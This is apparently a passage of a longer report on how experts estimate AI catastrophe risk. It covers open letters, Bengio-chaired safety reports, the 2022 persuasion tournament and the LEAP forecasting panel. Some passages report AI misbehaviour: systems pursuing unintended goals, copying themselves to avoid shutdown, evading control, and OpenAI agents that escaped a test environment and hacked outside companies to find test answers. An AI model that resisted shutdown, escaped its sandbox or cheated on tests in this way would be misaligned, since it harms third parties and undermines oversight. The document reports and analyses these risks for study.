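The comments on the 2026 letter show a similar range. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive" people must coordinate to slow the race. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. An anonymous Google employee supported spending time on understanding AI "even if the risk is very low".

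A few comments contain real forecasts. Michael Tontchev, who works on safety evaluations at Meta, expects superhuman AI within three to ten years. His prediction is easier to check than anything in the letter he signed. By July 2036 it should be possible to say whether he was right, if people can agree on what counts as superhuman.

### Refusals and replies

Altman complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", then signed the extinction statement two months later. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) points out that the statement had even less nuance but left out the contentious call for a pause. Hinton also signed only the second letter. According to Fortune, he had avoided criticizing any company while he worked at Google, which he left that spring. Neither man's absence from the first letter was good evidence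 that he dismissed the danger.

Futurism's *Steves Unite* lists Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, among the notable absences from the superintelligence statement. All three had signed the extinction statement in 2023. They also run organizations that develop advanced AI, so they had reason to object to a prohibition whatever they thought of the risk.

Other critics rejected the pause letter's emphasis. According to techyes' *Ai industry pause open letter societal harms*, the linguist Emily Bender called the letter a "hot mess", partly because she thought talk of doom helps AI companies by making their products seem more powerful than they are. The letter's first footnote supports its claim of "profound risks" by citing a paper Bender co-wrote on the dangers of large language models. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*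 reported that four experts were concerned about the letter's use of their work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a reply within days and accused the letter, in the title, of ignoring "the real risks" in favor of science-fiction ones.

The Future of Life Institute answered these criticisms in its FAQ. It agreed that discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power were serious, and argued that people can work on present and future harms together. In response to the charge of hype, it said it was assuming that human-level AI was possible, and admitted that it might be wrong. It also argued that nobody wins by building a system they can't control, and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

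The institute is right that people can care about both kinds of harm, but this doesn't fully answer critics who complain about attention, which is limited for any minister or newspaper. Bender's argument about who benefits doesn't show that either warning is false. It applies better to the extinction statement than to the pause letter, because the heads of the leading AI companies signed only the statement.

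Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticized "Pacing the Frontier" from the opposite side, calling it a good step but "softpedaling". The opening sentence says that a good outcome "is not guaranteed", which he considered too mild when experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilization is 2–20% or more than 90%. He also argued that readers might take "emerging risks" to mean today's security failures while signatories take it to mean human extinction.

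thezvi, who supports the letter, agrees that the phrase is ambiguous and thinks it should be. A call to "stop" would have lost many signatories, and the aim was to say as much as possible while keeping important people on board. That's a sensible way to build a coalition, but it makes the letter worse evidence of what its members expect. The wording that attracts the most signatures is usually the wording that reveals least about each signatory.

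### Three readings of one sentence

Later documents cite the extinction statement as evidence of researchers' opinions but differ on what it shows. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which Bengio chaired, says that several hundred AI researchers signed the statement "without explicitly referring to loss of control". The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Bengio also chaired, says that loss of control was among the concerns that led them to sign. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper by Bengio and others, cites the statement and an AI Impacts survey to support the claim that, "according to a large number of AI researchers", loss of control could be severe enough to cause extinction.

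The interim report's description is the most accurate. Loss of control probably motivated many signatories, including Bengio, but the sentence they signed covers extinction by any route, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus. Claims about why people signed should be based on evidence from the signatories, like the interviews with those who signed the pause letter. The survey is better support for the third claim, because one of its questions asked about humans' inability to control AI.

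### A paper with twenty-five authors

Co-authors of a scientific paper are responsible for its contents in a way that signatories of a letter are not. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) is a short paper that *Science* published in May 2024. Its 25 authors include Russell, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. It is therefore fair to attribute its central claim to each of them: "Without sufficient caution, we may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems." They add that unchecked progress could end in the "marginalization or extinction of humanity".

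The paper also explains how this might happen. Developers train AI systems with rewards that only partly capture what they want, and the training data can't cover every situation, so a system may end up with goals nobody intended. It could then pursue those goals by gaining people's trust, acquiring money, and copying itself across servers to avoid being shut down. Even without any scheming by AI, people might hand over control a little at a time, because companies and armies that insist on checking every AI decision could lose to competitors that don't.

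This is much more informative than a signature on a 22-word sentence, because readers can see which steps the authors accept. But it gives no probability. "May" and "could" are compatible with 1% or 50%, and the warning applies only if caution is insufficient. The authors call the text a "consensus paper", but they also write that there is a "lack of consensus" about how such risks arise and how to manage them, so the sole consensus it can refer to is their own.

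Bengio and colleagues write that people must take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform humans in many critical domains within "the current decade or the next", or by about 2040. If no such AI exists by then, they won't have been wrong, because they claimed only that it was possible. They make more definite recommendations, including that companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Someone who thinks the risk is low could also support that policy.

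One co-author, Dawn Song, also signed the extinction statement and "Pacing the Frontier". In a comment on the latter, she calls deliberate pacing a "potentially extreme measure" that people may never need. The three texts and her comment are consistent and give a fairly full picture of her position. She thinks the danger is real, wants preparation, and is wary of acting too soon. None of these sources includes a p(doom) estimate.

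### A report by people who disagree

Bengio again chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which had more than 100 contributors. Its senior advisers include Hinton and Russell, but also Narayanan and Thomas Dietterich, the critic of the AI Impacts surveys, and Kapoor was in the writing group. According to a disclaimer, the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of any of them, including Bengio, although he has ultimate responsibility for it. It would therefore be a mistake to quote a sentence from it as the opinion of "100 experts" or as Narayanan's own. The report is more useful as a description of where experts disagree.

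According to the report, a serious loss of control would require three things, and experts disagree about each.

- **Capability.** AI systems would have to be able to hide what they are doing, carry out long plans, and keep operating when people try to shut them down.
- **Propensity.** They would also have to use those abilities against human control, either because someone told them to or because they had acquired the wrong goals. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.
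- **Opportunity.** People would have to deploy them where they could do harm, for example with access to cloud computing or permission to move money.

Someone who rejects any one of these three claims can consider loss of control implausible, while someone who is worried about it must consider all three at least possible. Suppose two experts both give the first claim an 80% chance and, if it holds, the third a 50% chance. If one expert gives the second claim a 50% chance and the other gives it 5%, their overall estimates are 20% and 2%. They would seem to belong to opposing camps, though they disagree only about the second claim, that AI systems would turn their abilities against people.

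The report's account of the disagreement has held up better than its account of the technology. In February 2026, it judged that AI systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control and couldn't yet work on their own for long enough to cause it. The only cases then known of models disabling oversight were in simulations. By July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a real test environment and, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), hacked at least two outside companies. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* described highly autonomous, goal-directed AI systems as "an imminent concern", based on early signs.

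The July attack does not meet the report's definition of loss of control, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. But it bears on all three conditions. The agents were capable enough to find and exploit an unknown software flaw, and they had an opportunity because their test environment wasn't as isolated as OpenAI believed. According to The Decoder, they attacked Hugging Face to look for answers to the test they were taking. This is a problem for experts who expect monitoring to prevent dangerous behavior, since OpenAI's precautions didn't stop the agents before they broke into another company.

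## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts for the chances of disaster from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other causes. Participants argued about their forecasts in teams and could earn money for answering people who disagreed with them. By the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Both groups' forecasts changed little over the months of argument.

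### Participants, stages and rewards

About half the participants were superforecasters. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Those numbers must be swapped, because the same write-up shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. The experts typically worked in universities, research labs or think tanks, and only about 30 specialized in AI.

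The experts weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to figures quoted by a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Many people in that movement see AI as a leading threat to humanity. The 3% is therefore the view of about 30 volunteers, not of AI researchers in general.

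The tournament had four stages, the first three of which appear in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023):

1. Participants made their forecasts alone.
2. They joined online groups of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and discussed the questions.
3. The organizers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts. The merged teams argued again, and everyone submitted new individual forecasts.
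4. Participants made their last revisions, which closed on October 31.

The same source reports 59 questions, while the institute reports 172. The institute probably counted each deadline as a separate question, since many questions had deadlines of 2030, 2050 and 2100.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, participants could earn rewards for arguments that persuaded others, for correct forecasts of smaller events on the way to extinction (such as a limited nuclear exchange), and for guessing what other people would guess.

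### Reciprocal scoring

Organizers can pay for an accurate forecast about 2024 once 2024 is over. They can't do that for 2100, so for every date after 2030 the tournament used a method called reciprocal scoring. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, set it out as follows:

1. Recruit people with good forecasting records and split them into two groups that work independently.
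2. Ask each person to predict the median forecast of the other group.
3. Pay each person according to the squared distance between that prediction and the other group's actual median, with more money for a smaller distance.

The calculation doesn't use the real outcome, so the organizers can pay everyone straight away. The method is meant to encourage careful research, because people who expect the other group to research a question carefully can best predict its conclusions by doing the same.

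Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling, and any of these would win if all three gave it. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious modeling, they can win only by doing it too.

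A randomized experiment tested the method on questions whose answers the organizers could check. Forecasters who predicted each other's forecasts were as accurate as forecasters scored on the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with no reward for accuracy.

Paying participants to predict other people's forecasts relies on those who study a question carefully expecting others who do so to reach the same answer. They don't expect this on the risk of extinction from AI. Someone who believes the risk is 30%, but knows that superforecasters tend to say less than 1%, earns the most by predicting that they will say less than 1%. The tournament therefore asked for three numbers: the participant's own forecast, a prediction of the superforecasters' forecasts, and a prediction of the experts' forecasts. Participants could then be honest about their own view without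 losing money.

But the reciprocal score depended on each participant's two predictions about other people, not on their own forecast. The 0.38% and the 3% are the participants' own forecasts. The participants had spent months on the subject, which makes these forecasts better than answers to a 16-minute survey, but no money depended directly on them. Astral Codex Ten accepts this and argues that, without incentives either way, reasonable people with good track records can be trusted to be honest.

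The method also discourages people from using information they think others lack. Karger, Monrad and colleagues reply that such information rarely stays private in a large team. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This reply works for articles, but not for an argument that everyone has heard and only one person believes, which is closer to the situation with AI risk.

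Participants with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of extinction. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. Hadshar says there is some evidence that people who score well on this measure are also more accurate on short-range questions. But these results don't establish that the best forecasters are the least worried, because the top fifth included only five AI experts. The superforecasters' advantage also came from predicting other superforecasters, a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. The two groups predicted the experts' forecasts about equally well.

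### The median forecasts

The tournament defined AI catastrophe and extinction narrowly. A catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant that AI reduced the human population below 5,000.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
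| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Neither definition covers disempowerment. A participant who was sure that AI would take permanent control of the world by 2100 and leave eight billion people alive could truthfully have answered 0% to both questions. The 3% is therefore an estimate for a much narrower event than the 5% from AI Impacts' surveys, although the two figures look similar.

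The experts' median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 5.6 times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction was about 8 times as high. Ratios of medians are rough, but these suggest that the groups disagreed mostly about how likely AI was to kill at least a tenth of humanity, and less about how likely such a disaster was to kill nearly everyone.

Forecasters within each group also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, but in the tournament's published data, their highest estimate is about 100 billion times their lowest one above zero. Apart from two outliers, the AI experts' estimates are spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty.

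Superforecasters gave AI high priority despite their low estimates of its risk. They thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. In surveys before and after the tournament, the organizers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. But when the organizers asked in the second survey how to spend $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second.

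### 5% or one in 15 million

The organizers asked 912 college graduates some of the same questions. The graduates' median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI, the latter close to the AI experts' 3%.

In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw ten examples of known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), before answering in the form "1 in *X*". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

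Since 5% is 1 in 20, the first estimate fell by a factor of 750,000. Most of the graduates probably looked for a number that seemed small, and what seems small depends on the scale. People usually see percentages in settings such as elections, where 5% is low, and "1 in *X*" in settings such as lotteries, where 1 in 20 would be very high.

The experiment doesn't show which of the two formats is better. It also changed both the answer format and the examples, and someone who has just read about a 1-in-10-million event may give a lower number in any format. Commenters on the institute's announcement proposed separating the two effects by showing one group rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning, and the other group everyday events as odds, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five.

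A more important question is whether the experts' 3% depends as much on the question format. An employee of the institute, speaking personally in the same discussion, thought the format probably affected tournament participants less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters regularly work with probabilities. Another commenter accepted this but pointed out that an effect much smaller than a factor of a million would still be large. If the "1 in *X*" format lowered the experts' answers by a factor of only 10,000, their 3% would become about 1 in 330,000, which few people would cite as a reason for alarm.

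The tournament's results give some indirect evidence on this. Superforecasters answered in percentages, and their median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. The AI experts' median for 2030 was 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. Both groups were evidently willing to enter very small percentages, so reluctance to go below 1% probably doesn't explain their much higher answers for 2100. An effect as large as the public's is therefore unlikely among experts. A tenfold effect is still quite plausible, and it would be larger than the gap between the two groups for 2100.

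### Why four months of argument changed so little

Each team summarized its members' arguments, and Hadshar quotes the summaries at length. Skeptics stressed how difficult it would be to kill all but 5,000 people. They noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and roughly 10,000 belong to uncontacted tribes, and argued that an AI trying to avoid being switched off would have no reason to hunt these people down. One team compared them to raccoons, which it said an AI would also have no reason to exterminate.

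Worried participants replied that people could die without AI hunting them. For example, an AI might reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, or cool the planet so that a large bank of computers would run better. They added that an AI might also attack people to stop them from changing its goals.

The teams also disagreed about the pace of progress. Skeptics pointed to a long history of failed predictions about AI and doubted that bigger models alone would lead to general intelligence. The other side replied that recent progress had been faster than forecasters expected.

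Different expectations about timing explain only part of the gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070 and then give the probability of extinction by 2100. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The comparison isn't exact, because the original question asked about extinction caused by AI and the new one didn't specify a cause. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times after it, so most of the disagreement was about what would happen once such systems existed.

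In their 2025 article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues write that the failure to converge would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already believed, and did this more freely when the risk of being embarrassed by a wrong forecast was further off. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others were.

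That explanation isn't the only one that fits. Someone who sincerely expects the danger to come from systems that don't exist yet will also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Neither side risks embarrassment over its forecasts for 2100, because nobody will hold forecasters to them then, including the superforecasters who gave 0.38%.

Participants who commented on the institute's announcement had more mundane explanations. One, who described their team as a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames, had spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast. This participant often waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten the details. Another doubted that comment threads could change anyone's mind on such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. Another commenter said that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters,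 which means many teams must have lost some of the people who were supposed to persuade the others.

The institute also found that people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Knowledge of AI can't explain that pattern. The pattern suggests that people entered the tournament with a general sense of how fragile the world is, and that a week of discussing oxygen levels was unlikely to change it.

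### A second attempt with 22 people

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and much closer contact between them. It recruited 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read background material, debated online and talked on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

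The Forecasting Research Institute reports the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The skeptics had little to do with the concerned group's fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention that politicians and the public began paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

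These figures describe the views of the participants, not of any larger population. The organizers chose the participants because they disagreed strongly, and the concerned experts were referred by people in the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The project also defined catastrophe differently from the tournament, as either extinction or a collapse in which the population stays below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

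The 2023 project is evidence against the practical explanations for the tournament's failure. Its participants had calls, small groups and plenty of time, and each side could summarize the other's arguments well, but they still didn't converge.

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar testing group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Theoretical arguments did not persuade the skeptics, but they said a real demonstration would affect their views. The concerned participants said they would worry less if years passed without one.

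The organizers calculated that, for the median pair of participants, the answer to this question would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, a reduction of about 5%.

A numerical example shows why the number is so small. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the risk at 25% and a skeptic puts it at 1%, and both see a 20% chance that testers will find the dangerous abilities.

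| Result of the tests | Chance | Concerned forecaster moves to | Skeptic moves to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities found | 20% | 33% | 3% | 30 points |
| Nothing found | 80% | 23% | 0.5% | 22.5 points |

Both people change their minds in a sensible direction, but the average gap is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 22.5 = 24 points, the same as today. Whatever the numbers, if each person's current estimate already allows for what they might learn, a question can narrow the gap on average only when the two sides disagree about how it will turn out. Concerned and skeptical forecasters disagreed much less about 2030 than about 2100. The institute similarly says that if a single question could settle the matter, people would already disagree less.

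The skeptics and the concerned group also agreed more closely on some long-run questions than in their headline forecasts. Both expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group. When the organizers asked about the next thousand years and widened the list of bad outcomes to include a halving of the population or a miserable average quality of life, the skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

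Much of the disagreement was about speed. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Events by 2030 are unlikely to show which comparison is right for AI, although a few more years of very fast progress would make 2450 look implausible.

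The word "skeptic" is also somewhat misleading. One member of that group wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1% chance of a disaster that would kill 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

### The 2025 scoring

By mid-2025, the institute could score 38 of the tournament's questions. The biggest surprises were on the AI questions, where AI did far better on several tests than most participants had forecast.

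| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. If each result is treated as a yes-or-no question, the four probabilities give an average Brier score of about 0.82 for superforecasters and 0.58 for experts. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

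By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. They were more accurate on AI, where change was fast, and less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow. This helps explain why the two groups had nearly the same accuracy overall. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI questions show that superforecasters' general skill didn't protect them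 from a large error on this subject, but citing those questions alone as proof that experts are better forecasters would be misleading.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants' forecasts with two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either rule, though they did much better than the public. The tournament's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

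The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Their success therefore tells us less about how to forecast extinction, because a forecast that it won't happen will get the best score whenever people are still alive to check it.

### Short-range accuracy and long-run views

The institute had hoped to use short-range results to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. It sorted participants by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their forecasts of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these forecasts were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

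If the most accurate forecasters had nearly all been alarmed about AI, or nearly all relaxed, there would have been a detectable correlation between accuracy and concern. The results therefore don't support dismissing the experts' 3% on the grounds that more accurate forecasters were less worried, or claiming that the people who foresaw the Olympiad result also foresee catastrophe.

The tournament could easily have missed a real but moderate relationship, so it doesn't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-run questions. With *n* people, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√(*n* − 1). For all 169 participants that is 0.08, so a measured correlation between roughly −0.15 and 0.15 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For the 29 AI experts it is 0.19, and the range is roughly −0.37 to 0.37.

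Luck makes the problem worse because a score based on 38 questions measures skill imperfectly, which pulls the observed correlation toward zero. The observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the share of variation in scores that reflects skill. If skill accounts for a quarter of the variation and luck for the rest, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and low estimates of risk would appear as 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, and the institute would have reported no relationship.

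There were also fewer than 38 independent tests. The results on the four AI benchmarks all depended on how quickly language models improved, so someone who misjudged that would have missed all four. The questions about hydrogen and carbon capture have little to do with AI.

A commenter on the institute's announcement quotes its report as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least worried about AI. Asking more questions would reduce the role of luck, but if the two groups make the same predictions about the next few years, scoring those predictions can't favor either group.

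The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, both groups will score badly, with Brier scores of 0.83 for the experts and 0.98 for the superforecasters, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Since the tournament, the institute has also started a standing panel that regularly asks experts for new forecasts.

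## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, began surveying a standing panel about AI, and it plans to do so monthly for at least three years. In spring 2026 the panel's median expert gave a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The institute also corrected one of its first results, a "23% chance" of rapid AI progress by 2030, because the 23% was the average answer to a different question.

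### The panel and its questions

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe the first three surveys. Besides 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public, 339 experts completed at least one of them:

- 119 AI policy specialists, many from think tanks such as RAND and Brookings
- 76 computer scientists, 41 of them professors
- 76 people in the AI industry, including 20 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia
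- 68 economists, most of them professors

The institute looked for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, and more than half of those on the panel work in policy or economics. In the AI Impacts surveys, by contrast, "experts" means AI researchers.

Each survey has five or six questions, with background data and a written rule for settling each one. Panelists explain their forecasts in writing, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey. Experts earn up to $2,000 a year for taking part, and the institute awards prizes for accuracy and good explanations. The rules can be strict. One question was when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the US government suspended foreign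 nationals' access to two Anthropic models two days after that survey closed. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

With a panel, researchers can question the same people repeatedly and see whether each person's answers change. When the average answer changes between two separate surveys, as it did between the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023, people may have changed their minds or different people may have replied. Researchers can also score panel members on questions that resolve soon and then look at their long-range forecasts, as the institute tried to do with the tournament.

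A panel can still have non-response bias. The institute's main lists had 4,013 names, and 280 of those people took part, or about 7%. Most of the other experts presumably came through referrals. In the first survey, 28% of the experts had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people on the original lists, and 8% worked at top AI labs, compared with 18%. The institute corrects for this by counting answers from experts with ties to effective altruism about half as much and answers from lab employees about twice as much. This weighting hardly changed the results, but it only corrects for measured traits. If enthusiasts were more likely to join than skeptics of the same age, job and background, the weighted results would still be too enthusiastic.

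Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the paper, has argued that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. His involvement is consistent with that view because the first three surveys covered topics such as electricity use and working hours, which people can later measure.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

One question in the first survey was harder to settle. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops cures for cancer on its own. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. On average, they predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario.

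In their November 10, 2025 paper, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario. But that figure is a predicted share of votes, not a probability. For example, someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win.

Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress. She also knows that people will disagree about what they have seen. If progress is rapid, she expects 90% of the panel to say so. If it isn't, she expects 20% to call it rapid anyway. The average share she should expect is

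0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 20% = 27%

If the institute reported her answer as a probability, it would nearly triple her estimate.

More generally, let *p* be her probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of votes for "rapid" that she expects if progress is rapid, and *b* the share if it isn't. Her answer is *s* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, so *p* = (*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*). The same answer of 23% can then come from people with very different beliefs:

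| Expected votes for "rapid" if progress is rapid | Expected votes for "rapid" if it isn't | Probability of rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 0% | 46% |

The paper's wording was right only for someone who expected the whole panel to vote the same way and be correct.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post by the blogger titotal, points out that the paper mixed up three questions. The main text described the probability of rapid progress, a footnote described the probability that the panel would choose "rapid", and the survey itself had asked for the share of panelists who would choose it. Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the error, and titotal, who blogs there, pursued it with the paper's authors.

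If the authors could confuse these, the panelists could too, especially since they had to read a question three and a half pages long. One superforecaster admitted misreading it. Even panelists who read it correctly needed to know how the institute would score them. The institute used squared errors, which reward predicting the average share, 27% in the example. With absolute errors, 20%, the share in the more likely case, would have been a better answer. titotal doubts that many people worked this out during a survey, and concludes that nobody can be sure what the 23% means, however carefully the authors describe it.

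Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher. Someone who expected less could still predict votes for "slow", since panelists would be choosing the best match. But seeing such a scenario labeled "slow" may have changed people's idea of normal progress, which would be a framing effect.

The authors defended the question in three ways. First, people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, in which case a direct question could not be scored, but votes can still be counted. Second, they trust the panel's collective judgment more than any one member's. Ezra Karger, a co-author, gave the example of a stubborn panelist, Bob, who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Asking Bob to predict his peers' votes separates his opinion from theirs and lets the institute reward him for accuracy. Third, Karger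 said that several pieces of evidence supported each of the paper's five main findings, so the error had little effect on the results.

The first defense justifies asking a question that can be scored, but not reporting the answer as something else. As for Bob, titotal replies that a single number can't distinguish the two opinions. A panelist who answers 50% may think rapid progress is as likely as not and the panel will recognize it, or may think the panel will vote at random. The suggested remedy is to ask people directly for their probability of rapid progress, and then also about the panel's votes.

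Karger's third point is mostly right. One of the paper's five findings was that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do, and the paper also supported it with forecasts about jobs and mathematics. If panelists expected some votes for "rapid" regardless of what happened, their real probability of rapid progress was probably below 23%, which would strengthen the contrast with the company heads. Still, people tend to quote single figures from long papers, and this one concerns the question most readers care about.

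Murphy and colleagues corrected three passages of their paper, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. A copy on etcjournal.com still has the original wording, so a writer could quote it exactly and repeat the mistake. The paper also reports an unrelated 23%, the share of experts whose own median forecast had AI scoring at least 90% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

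### What changed in nine months

In April and May 2026, the institute repeated a question from the first survey for the first time. The question uses a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panelists gave a probability for each level that AI might reach by 2040.

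The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of people who took both surveys:

| Group | Average expected level, summer 2025 | Average expected level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

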